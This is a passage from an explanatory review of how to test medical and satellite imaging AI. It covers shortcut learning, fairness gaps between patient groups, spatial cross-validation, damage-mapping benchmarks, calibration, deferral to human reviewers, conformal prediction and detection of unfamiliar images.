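This alone did not prove that the model was using the hospital as a cue, since Indiana's images could have been harder for other reasons. So the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two sources, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, the model did about as well on Indiana's images as on images from the training sources. When the rates were 9% at one source and 1% at the other, its results improved on images from those sources but not on Indiana's.

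An ordinary held-out test set can't reveal this problem because it contains the same link between hospital and disease as the training set. Adding more sources doesn't necessarily help either. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026), a study of an imaging method that combines light and ultrasound, makes the point that using more devices reduces the risk only if sick and healthy patients are well balanced across them.

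*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, chest X-ray models picked up on the fonts of hospitals' text annotations, on chest drains, and on whether staff had taken the image with a portable machine while the patient lay down. Very sick patients are more likely to be lying down.

Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a chosen disease while leaving the rest of the image largely unchanged. They took X-rays with no reported findings, made six versions of each with a different disease added to each version, and ran four existing models on the edited images. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected, yet adding a lung mass raised its scores by 20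 to 58 percentile points across the findings tested. Part of what the models learned seems to be that sick people tend to have several conditions at once.

The size of the effect is uncertain because, for most of the other diseases, the editing tool also enlarged the heart by mistake in 35–50% of images, so some of the models' extra flags were correct. Training a new model on both real and edited images removed most of the effect and improved its AUC for five of six diseases on outside data. But each edited image had only one disease added, and the new model tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present, which could matter for the many hospital patients who have both.

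Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain instead. It then performs worse on untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues later found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, using MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and report text. This doesn't establish that the problem is shrinking, because the two studies trained their models differently and some images were mislabelled. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. Such errors mix the two groups and may hide part of the gap.

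A model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use that information when it diagnoses. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and describes an attempt by Zhang to remove the hospital's signature from a model of tissue slides. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The small drop for disease could mean that the model lost a shortcut, or that it also lost some real information about disease, since hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. Testing the model on new hospitals would help to show which explanation is right.

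### A good average and a bad group

An overall figure mostly reflects the largest group of patients. In this invented test, a model finds 89% of cases overall:

| Patients with the disease | Number | Found | Missed | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% | 90–94% |
| 80 and over | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% | 52–72% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 89% | 87–91% |

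The older patients make up a tenth of the cases but more than a third of the misses. If the test had included only 13 of these cases and the model had found 8, the detection rate would also be 62%, but the margin of error would be about 26 points, too large to tell whether there was a problem. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough cases from each. When Pedersen and colleagues compared two makes of X-ray machine, the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of them, too few to calculate a confidence interval.

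In the same way, averages can hide poor performance on a single finding. In *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a general "abnormal" model had a sensitivity of 82% in an outside test on 1,092 X-rays. A companion model for individual findings caught every collapsed lung but only 55% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air.

The most thorough recent study of performance gaps between patient groups is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the demographic attribute. They focused on under-diagnosis, where a model misses a patient's illness. Under-diagnosis rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and they also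 differed by sex and race. Models whose internal features carried more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they used these attributes as shortcuts.

### Does a correction carry over?

Developers can shrink such gaps in training, for example by giving more weight to the group with the worst results or by penalising the model for encoding age or race. When Yang and colleagues tried this in Boston, several methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. But for models that label a scan "no finding", smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration, so the same score could mean different risks for different groups. Any threshold based on how harmful each type of error is would then be wrong for at least one group.

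When the researchers tested the models on five other collections, from the US, Spain and Vietnam, those with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere. A small fairness gap in Boston predicted a small gap elsewhere much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more there was only a weak positive relationship.

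For example, one model trained on Stanford's data wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate when tested on Stanford's own data, with no measurable gap. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and Tübingen, reports more encouraging results. They replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray model with a different type of classifier and added active learning, in which the developers choose the most informative extra examples to train on. Gaps by sex, age and race shrank both on the original data and on data from another hospital.

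The two results are compatible. The Stanford and Tübingen team showed that one method helped when it moved between two American collections. Yang and colleagues tested, across many more combinations, whether the model that is fairest on its original data is also the fairest on outside data. They too found that some corrections transfer better than others. On outside data, models that encoded less demographic information had smaller gaps than models chosen for having the smallest gap on their original data. But a correction may do little even on the original data. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on the NIH images and found no significant difference in how widely AUC varied between groups.

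The evidence favours a hospital measuring performance gaps between groups of its own patients, whatever the supplier has done to reduce them elsewhere. The hospital should look at the error rates in each group as well as the difference between them, because a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best.

### Outside hospitals and competing products

Many published models have never been tested on outside data. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) reviewed 40 studies of AI for fractures and found that 11 tested their models on data from an institution that had no part in development, and one tested its model prospectively, on patients as they arrived. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* that foundation models often classify disease substantially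 less accurately on outside data.

A model that passes tests at several hospitals can still fail at the next one. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that multi-site tests can miss failures if nobody considers who the patients were. In a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend checking a model's accuracy on the target population before use.

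A hospital choosing between products learns most by running them all on the same local scans. When seven chest X-ray products were compared in Sheffield, their sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and their specificity from 58.9% to 98.4% (AuntMinnie, *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*). The products agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Three of them found nothing in an X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a textbook sign of cancer. All seven had the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*).

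The AUCs differed much less than the sensitivities, so some of this spread comes from the suppliers' choice of threshold. But products that raised more false alarms did not always find more cancers. The lowest specificity (58.9%) and the lowest overall accuracy (58.7%) almost certainly belong to the same product. If so, it found about 32 of the 72 visible cancers and raised about 2,100 false alarms. In their own reports, the radiologists had found 43 of these cancers, with about 70 false alarms.

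Maiter and colleagues advise choosing a product based on what happens after it flags a patient. If a flagged patient goes straight to CT, the hospital needs high specificity. Compared with the radiologists' reports, the products would have caused between 10 and 2,039 unnecessary CT scans in this group, at a cost of £1,200 to £244,000. If the flag only moves an X-ray up the reporting list, high sensitivity matters more. The results come from one hospital with one X-ray system, so another hospital should not simply copy the ranking.

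Smaller comparisons show similar trade-offs. In the study with CT as the reference, one product was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific for all three. Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that a team in Munich compared three fracture products, which did reasonably well on simple fractures but had limited accuracy for multiple fractures and dislocations. A hospital that buys such a tool for its trauma unit should test it on trauma patients.

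Total sensitivity may also be the wrong basis for choosing a product if radiologists will still read every scan. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests running the software on cases that the hospital's own reporters are known to have missed. Sheffield's radiologists missed 29 of the 72 visible cancers. Suppose product A finds 50 cancers, including all 43 that the radiologists found and 7 that they missed, while product B finds 45, including 15 that they missed. Product A finds more cancers on its own, but the radiologists would find 50 in total with product A and 58 with product B. These totals assume that the radiologists accept every correct flag, which an offline test can't establish.

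## Testing a satellite model on new places and events

Testers of medical models put all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set. Satellite images have no natural unit like the patient. Developers usually cut one large image of a city into thousands of square tiles, and neighbouring tiles may show two halves of the same street at the same moment. If a developer splits the tiles at random, almost every test tile will border a training tile. The test then measures how well the model works a few metres from its training data, and the model may do much worse in another city.

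Geographers call this resemblance between nearby places spatial autocorrelation. Its range depends on what is being mapped. Roof materials can change from one street to the next, while rainfall may hardly change over 100 kilometres.

### A forest map that worked only near its training data

The effect can be very large. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues trained a model to predict forest biomass (the weight of the trees per hectare) in central Africa from satellite, climate and terrain data. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in five countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares.

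They first used ordinary cross-validation. They divided the squares at random into ten groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in biomass (an R² of 0.53), and its typical error was 19%.

Then they divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one whole cluster at a time, a form of spatial cross-validation. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%, barely better than the 27.7% error from predicting the average biomass everywhere. In another test, they removed all training data within a set distance of each test square. R² was about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and close to zero beyond 100.

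Two further checks suggest an explanation. A model given only the coordinates of each square predicted biomass about as well as the full model. The satellite and environmental data were also distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The full model was probably using these data to infer roughly where each square was and predicting the biomass typical of that area, much as the pneumonia models in the previous section could use the hospital as a cue for disease.

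### Choosing a test that matches the job

Researchers in many fields now use spatial cross-validation, but it can underestimate a map's accuracy. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, point out that a map covers places close to the training data as well as remote ones. Testing only on remote places measures the model's accuracy where prediction is hardest.

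Researchers treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth so that they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They trained models on 500 points at a time and compared several estimates of the error with the real one. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the training points were spread across the whole area, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in both situations, and did so severely when the researchers excluded all training data within 350 kilometres of each test point.

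The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Wadoux and colleagues agree that random cross-validation overstates a model's accuracy when measurements come in dense clusters with large gaps between them, as Ploton and colleagues' did.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with more sampling patterns. As a compromise, they propose splitting the data so that the distances between test and training points match the distances over which the model will have to predict. This gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely separate region. Even spatial cross-validation was too optimistic there, because conditions differed from anything in the training data.

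For damage maps, this means holding out whatever will be new when people use the model:

| Held out of training | Situation that the test imitates |
|---|---|
| Random tiles | An analyst labels scattered parts of an image and the model fills in the rest |
| Whole scenes | An analyst labels some scenes and the model maps others from the same disaster |
| Whole cities | The model maps another city hit by the same disaster |
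| Whole disasters | The model maps a new disaster with no labels from it |

A tool like HASTE, which trains a new model for each disaster, doesn't need to pass the hardest of these tests. But testing it on random tiles would still overstate its accuracy if the analyst had labelled only a few neighbourhoods. A ready-made model that an agency wants to run within minutes of receiving an image needs the whole-disaster test. Holding out whole cities is a weaker substitute. Cioppa and colleagues describe a study of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye that held out cities, and note that the cities were too alike to show how the method would work on buildings of a different style.

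### Marking where a test result applies

Even a well-chosen test gives an average, and some parts of the map may be unlike anything in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a way to mark the "area of applicability", the part of a map where the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average. It compares the input data at each location with the training data:

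1. Put the input variables on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model, so that differences in irrelevant variables count for little.
2. For each location on the map, measure the distance to the most similar training example. "Distance" here means difference in the weighted inputs rather than kilometres.
3. Divide by the average distance between training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 if a training example has identical inputs, and above 1 if even the nearest example is further away than training examples typically are from each other.
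4. Calculate the index for every training example too, comparing it only with examples outside its own cross-validation group.
5. Take the 95th percentile of those training values as the cut-off. Locations above it are outside the area of applicability.

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks with known answers. On average, the model's error closely matched the cross-validation error inside the area but was considerably higher outside it. The usual uncertainty estimates can miss this increase. For a random forest, the type of model they used, the estimate is based on how much its many separate predictions vary, but this variation doesn't necessarily grow as the inputs become less familiar.

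The cut-off depends on how the tester split the data. In a random split, every training example has very similar examples in the other groups, so the cut-off is low and the area where the accuracy applies is small. Linnenbrink and colleagues found that random cross-validation gave a very high accuracy that applied to only a limited area. A developer who publishes such an accuracy should therefore also publish the area it applies to.

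One odd training example can bring a large region inside the boundary. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training examples lie within the cut-off, which shows where training data are sparse. A harder problem is that similar inputs can have different meanings. Two towns may have the same tin roofs but reinforced walls in one and loose brick in the other, and the index would treat them as alike. The method was designed for tables of variables such as temperature and rainfall, so for a neural network that works on images, developers would have to measure distances between the network's internal features instead.

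### Benchmarks and the next disaster

xBD, the most widely used benchmark for damage models, contains satellite images from before and after 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019. Annotators outlined more than 850,000 buildings and labeled each as having no damage, minor damage or major damage, or as destroyed. The original baseline model scored 0.27 out of 1. The best model in a later comparison that Cioppa and colleagues cite scored 0.82, although the two scores may have been calculated slightly differently.

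It is hard to know how much of this progress would carry over to a new disaster. Cioppa and colleagues could not tell from xBD's official documentation whether its training and test sets share regions. If they do, xBD scores may be inflated for the same reason as the first result for the African forests.

Direct tests of transfer have been discouraging. Valentijn and colleagues (2020) studied it across 13 disasters, and *HASTE* cites their work as confirming that a model trained on past events loses accuracy on a new one. Models have also been tested on BRIGHT, a newer dataset that combines ordinary and radar images of 14 disasters, and scored by mean intersection over union. For each damage class, this metric divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area that either covers, and then averages across classes. Models scored around 50% with full training labels,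 but under 40% on average for a disaster from which they had no labels. A few labelled examples from the new disaster raised scores by up to 4 to 6 points, which was not enough to close the gap.

### What a single score hides

Most damage benchmarks rank models by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Cioppa and colleagues criticise relying on this or any other single score. Suppose 1,000 buildings in a city are damaged. Model A finds 900 of them and raises 600 false alarms, while model B finds 600 and raises 67. Both have an F1 of 0.72. If a false alarm causes one unit of harm and a miss causes 20, model A causes 2,600 units and model B causes 8,067. If each error causes one unit, model B is better, with 467 units against 700.

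Middling F1 scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on how common damage is. Flagging every building gives an F1 of 0.57 in a town where 40% of buildings are damaged, and about 0.10 where 5% are. A model that scores 0.5 is therefore worse than flagging every building in the first town and far better in the second. Cioppa and colleagues mention a 2026 contest to detect illegal waste dumping in which all the entries did acceptably on the test set. On the separate data used to judge the contest, none had a higher F1 than a method with no skill.

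They recommend using several scores, considering each use of the map separately, and paying more attention to whether the ranking of methods is stable than to the scores themselves. Users would decide which errors matter most. This makes it harder to name a single best method, but an agency that has already decided how bad a miss is can do the calculation above itself.

Keeping the test data secret helps only for a while, because developers learn a little about the hidden answers from every score they receive. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest for AI, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that developers were fitting their systems to those tasks.

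For damage mapping, Cioppa and colleagues favour a "sealed exam", an idea they take from Cruz and Aji. Developers submit finished systems before the exam. An independent party then runs them all in the same way on tasks no developer has seen, and afterwards publishes the tasks and scoring code so others can check the results. The published tasks may end up in training data, so the next exam needs newly labelled images.

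New disasters could supply those images. Organisers might freeze the entries in January and test them on events over the next twelve months. With a tool like HASTE, they would have to freeze the procedure instead of the model and give every team the same number of hours for labelling. Even then, the winner might not do best in the next disaster. Cioppa and colleagues know of no reliable way to predict how methods will rank on new data.

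### Checking a finished map with a random sample

An agency that already has a map can measure its accuracy directly by checking a probability sample of the buildings. Wadoux and colleagues and Linnenbrink and colleagues both regard this as the only way to get an unbiased figure. Every building must have some chance of selection, and the checkers must know that chance. Visiting only the buildings along passable roads would not qualify. With a probability sample, spatial autocorrelation is no longer a problem, because places near and far from the training data enter the sample in known proportions.

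The standard guide for maps of land change is *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* by Olofsson and colleagues (2014). The same method works for buildings. Suppose a map covers 100,000 buildings and flags 20,000 of them as damaged. Checkers draw 200 buildings at random from those the map flagged and 200 from those it did not:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
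|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on the map | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Buildings checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found to be damaged | 160 (80%) | 20 (10%) | 180 |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 16,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

Each flagged building in the sample stands for 100 buildings on the map, and each unflagged one stands for 400. The estimate is therefore 24,000 damaged buildings, 4,000 more than the number of flags. To find the 95% margin of error, the checkers combine the uncertainty from the two groups:

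1.96 × √(20,000² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 80,000² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 3,500.

Recall is 16,000 out of 24,000, or about 67%, with a margin of roughly 9 points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 160 out of 180, or 89%. That figure is too high because flagged buildings make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the map, so the sample contains too few missed buildings. Xiao and colleagues (2024), cited in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026), blame disproportionate test sets for inflated accuracy in remote sensing research generally. Precision is 80% with or without the weights because it concerns only flagged buildings.

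About 90% of the variance in the estimated total comes from the unflagged group. Checking 100 flagged and 300 unflagged buildings would reduce the margin to about 3,100 for the same amount of work. Most of these checks would be on buildings that look fine, but that group contains a third of the damaged buildings in this example.

The margin covers only sampling error. *HASTE* describes a built-in report that estimates the total number of damaged buildings with a 95% interval, but its checkers usually judge the sampled buildings from the same satellite image rather than on the ground. If a quarter of the damaged buildings in the example looked intact from above, the real total would be 32,000, well outside the interval. The estimate also leaves out buildings missing from the footprint layer, because they cannot be sampled.

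A sample large enough to measure the map's accuracy across a city may be too small for one neighbourhood, just as a sample of patients may be too small for one group within it. An agency that wants to know whether the map is less accurate in poor districts therefore has to plan a larger sample there from the start.

### What geospatial foundation models change

Developers train most geospatial foundation models on huge collections of unlabelled satellite images, often by hiding about 75% of each image and having the model reconstruct the rest. They can then adapt the model to a task such as damage mapping with relatively few labelled examples.

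The saving in labels is well supported. *HASTE* reports an experiment in which a pretrained model turned each building in xBD's post-disaster images into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier used to label the building damaged or intact. The table below compares the AUCs of a foundation model, a version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images, with those of ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on the damage labels.

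| Share of labels used | Foundation model with simple classifier | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.89 | not tested |
| 10% | 0.91 | not tested |
| 100% | not tested | 0.88 |

The foundation model did about as well with 5% of the labels as the conventional network did with all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the foundation model, because it had a separate classifier for each disaster, while a single conventional network covered them all. Pretraining specifically on satellite images seems to matter little, since a small DINOv3 model without it reached 0.90 with 10% of the labels.

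Gains in final accuracy are smaller. In 2024, a simple U-Net, a standard network for labelling pixels, detected buildings better than two well-known foundation models on a benchmark called PhilEO Bench. On PANGAEA, a benchmark of nine datasets, the first foundation model to consistently beat U-Nets trained from scratch was TerraMind, which IBM, the European Space Agency and NASA released in 2025. It led by about 1 percentage point with one type of image and 4 points with several. On xBD itself, the best of eight foundation models scored 0.78 at detecting changes between the two images, while a specialised damage model scored 0.82.

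Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations (2025) reduced errors by an average of 23.9% compared with the best existing methods across 15 evaluations. But when each class had only one labelled example, as might happen just after a disaster, it had a clear advantage in only 5 of the 15. Each of its pixels covers 100 square metres, which is larger than many houses. Its public data also summarise whole years, so a single collapsed house could easily go undetected.

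None of these results shows that a foundation model can map damage in an unfamiliar region without local labels. The *HASTE* experiment tested its classifiers on new scenes, but only from disasters that already had labels. Cioppa and colleagues conclude that damage mapping has had no decisive breakthrough and that new events and regions are still the main difficulty.

A better test would be to train the classifier on 18 of xBD's 19 disasters and score it on the one left out, repeating this for each disaster. Testers would also have to check the pretraining data, because a model pretrained on images from all over the world may already have been trained on unlabelled pictures of the "unseen" city, including some of the ruins. To rule out earlier training on the ruins, the test images have to show a disaster that happened after pretraining ended.

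## Deciding when a system should withhold or flag its answer

Even a model that passes its tests will be wrong about some scans and some buildings. Developers can have it refer doubtful cases to a person, but they first need a score that identifies those cases. The obvious candidate is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

To check whether a model is calibrated, so that its probabilities match what actually happens, testers group cases with known answers by stated probability and count the positives in each group. This invented example covers 1,000 scans:

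| Stated probability | Scans | Scans with the disease | Observed frequency | Probability after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 72 | 12% | 12% |
| 30% | 200 | 72 | 36% | 36% |
| 70% | 100 | 64 | 64% | 64% |
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 88% |

The probabilities are too extreme, a common fault in neural networks. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

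Developers can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, list three common methods. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant *T*:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*,

where *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a separate set of labelled cases. The last column of the table uses *T* = 1.5. The ranking of the scans stays the same, so the AUC does too. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which helps when all the probabilities are too high or too low. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, but needs more data to do so reliably.

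A correction fitted to one set of images may not work on another. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to judge whether thyroid nodules were cancerous. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.029 to 0.014 on held-out images from the same collection. On a second collection, with the correction unchanged, the error was 0.19. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that there was also a distribution shift when 12 National Health Service sites in Britain tried Google's mammography system, and that the system needed new thresholds.

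Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Answering only some of the cases

In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the other cases to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers but more work for people.

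Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, measured this trade-off on 811 patients whose diagnoses a biopsy had confirmed:

| Patients answered | Errors | Error rate | Errors expected if deferral were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 (100%) | 94 | 11.6% | 94 |
| 731 (90%) | 67 | 9.2% | 85 |
| 651 (80%) | 43 | 6.6% | 75 |

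The first 80 patients deferred include 27 whom the model had got wrong, so a radiologist would re-examine about two correct answers for every error. That much extra work seems reasonable, but many confident errors remain. In a stricter test, the researchers set the cut-off on separate patients before applying it. The model then deferred 76 patients, and among the rest it called 46 cancers benign, or 17% of all the cancers.

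RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the most encouraging results, which come from a Dutch simulation of breast screening. Researchers set the cut-offs on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI decided alone in the 38% of cases where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The simulated programme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every one, and recalled about as many women. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it decided and 0.87 on those it left to the radiologists.

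Much of the reduction in radiologists' work came from selecting cases by uncertainty. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have had 91% of the work under a more conventional split, where they read the examinations with the highest cancer scores. The study used old readings, so it could not show whether radiologists would behave differently if they saw only the uncertain cases. The AI alone would also have made 19% of the recall decisions, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

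Besides looking at the probability, developers can measure uncertainty by training several networks and seeing how much they disagree, or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. So far the extra effort has brought little benefit. In the thyroid study, disagreement among the five networks was worse at identifying errors than plain confidence. Nazarov and colleagues found no clear gain from adding the disagreement between two images of the same patient, and in the Dutch study the simpler measures did at least as well as the more intensive ones.

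Plain confidence is useful for deciding when to defer only if it varies between cases. In tests of general-purpose vision-language models on brain MRI, *Answer or Defer?* (2026) found that most models stated exactly the same confidence, such as 0.90, for hundreds of images. A cut-off has to accept or defer all of those images together.

Moving a system to a new hospital can increase both radiologists' workload and the system's error rate. Sadib and colleagues' system suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy or sends the image to a radiologist. On the original collection, it sent 31% of images to a radiologist, and 95% of its biopsy suggestions were for cancers. With equivalent settings on the outside collection, it sent 63% to a radiologist, and only 62% of its biopsy suggestions were for cancers. Cancer was less common there (38% of images rather than 71%), but that alone would have lowered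 the share of correct biopsy suggestions only to about 83%. Referring more images is a sensible response to unfamiliar data, but it did not keep the remaining answers as reliable as before. A hospital that had based its staffing on the original figures would also have about twice as many images to review as expected.

For maps, developers also have to decide what unit the system should defer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out that deferring single pixels leaves reviewers with scattered fragments, while deferring whole images discards good predictions. For a damage map, the building is probably the best unit, since an analyst can check one building at a time.

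### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses. The standard version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a 10% error target:

1. Set aside 500 labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
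2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (500 + 1) = 450.9, rounded up to 451. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct. Keep every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

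Suppose the 451st score is 0.85. For a new building, the model gives "intact" a probability of 0.55, "damaged" 0.35 and "destroyed" 0.10. The three scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. Only the first two are below 0.85, so the set is "intact or damaged". The system could answer when a set contains one label and pass the building to an analyst when it contains more.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its true score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it lands in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this requires no assumptions about the model. A poor model gets the same guarantee but produces larger sets.

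The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With any one calibration set of 500 cases, the long-run figure will usually be between 87% and 93%. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 89.7% for a 90% target, which is therefore unremarkable.

The guarantee also does not apply to each subgroup separately. If 80% of buildings are concrete and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the overall rate will still be 90% even if the sets for the remaining mud-brick buildings contain it only 70% of the time. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but they need enough calibration cases from each. With a 10% error target and fewer than nine cases in a group, the only valid set is one that contains every possible answer.

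The guarantee also does not apply separately to the single-label answers. If 60% of cases get a single label and all the errors fall among them, one in six of those answers is wrong, even though the system meets its 10% error target overall.

The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift, because scores from a new hospital may tend to be higher than the calibration scores. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* shows this with retinal scans. At one new site, the sets from two of the models contained the right diagnosis only 85% and 75% of the time. Recalculating the cut-offs with a tenth of the new site's images, labelled by experts, raised both figures to about 95%. The new cut-off made the second model's poor performance visible but did not improve it, and the share of patients who got a single diagnosis from that model fell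 from 95% to 21%.

In satellite imaging, *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) applies conformal prediction to images that record many wavelengths of light, giving each pixel a set of possible land types. The researchers make these sets smaller by combining each pixel's scores with those of related pixels nearby.

A guarantee that holds on average across a map may not hold in a particular part of it. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) therefore gives more weight to calibration points near the location being predicted. This helps where nearby points exist, but a newly damaged town may have none.

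Another problem is that the method treats 500 calibration cases as 500 separate pieces of evidence, even when they are neighbouring pixels. *PathoSafe*, a study of microscope images, found that a similar guarantee held in only 20% of trials when researchers counted cells from the same slide as independent. Calibrating by slide fixed this, but the guarantee became much looser because there were few slides. A damage map calibrated on 500 buildings from two streets would probably have the same weakness.

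### Recognising unfamiliar images

A chest X-ray model given an image of a knee will still produce a probability of pneumonia. Deferring uncertain cases doesn't reliably catch such images, because the model may be confident about them. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that deferring 5% of cases raised accuracy on brain MRI from 96% to 98%, but the researchers had no atypical images to test the rule on.

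The simplest safeguard is to read the image file's header, which usually records the body part and scanner. The header doesn't record ink on a patient's skin or an unusual disease, so for those developers use a detector that scores how far an image is from the training data. Some detectors check for low confidence in the model's output. Others compare the network's internal features for the new image with those for its training images, much as the area of applicability does for maps.

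Researchers test a detector by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and calculating an AUC for how well it tells them apart. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) includes three such tests. In one, the model had learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from a single type of brain MRI. The unfamiliar images ranged from the same type of scan on a different scanner, through brains with strokes or tumours, to hearts and abdomens. The researchers ran 24 detectors on all three tests and found that the best ones for ordinary photographs were often not the best for medical images.

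Detectors are much better at catching obvious changes than subtle ones. In another set of tests on brain scans, *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.94 for a different type of scan, 0.70 for a different population and 0.68 for a different diagnosis. For scans from Africa it was 0.60, not far above guessing. A hospital there could install the detector, see few warnings and wrongly conclude that the model suited its patients.

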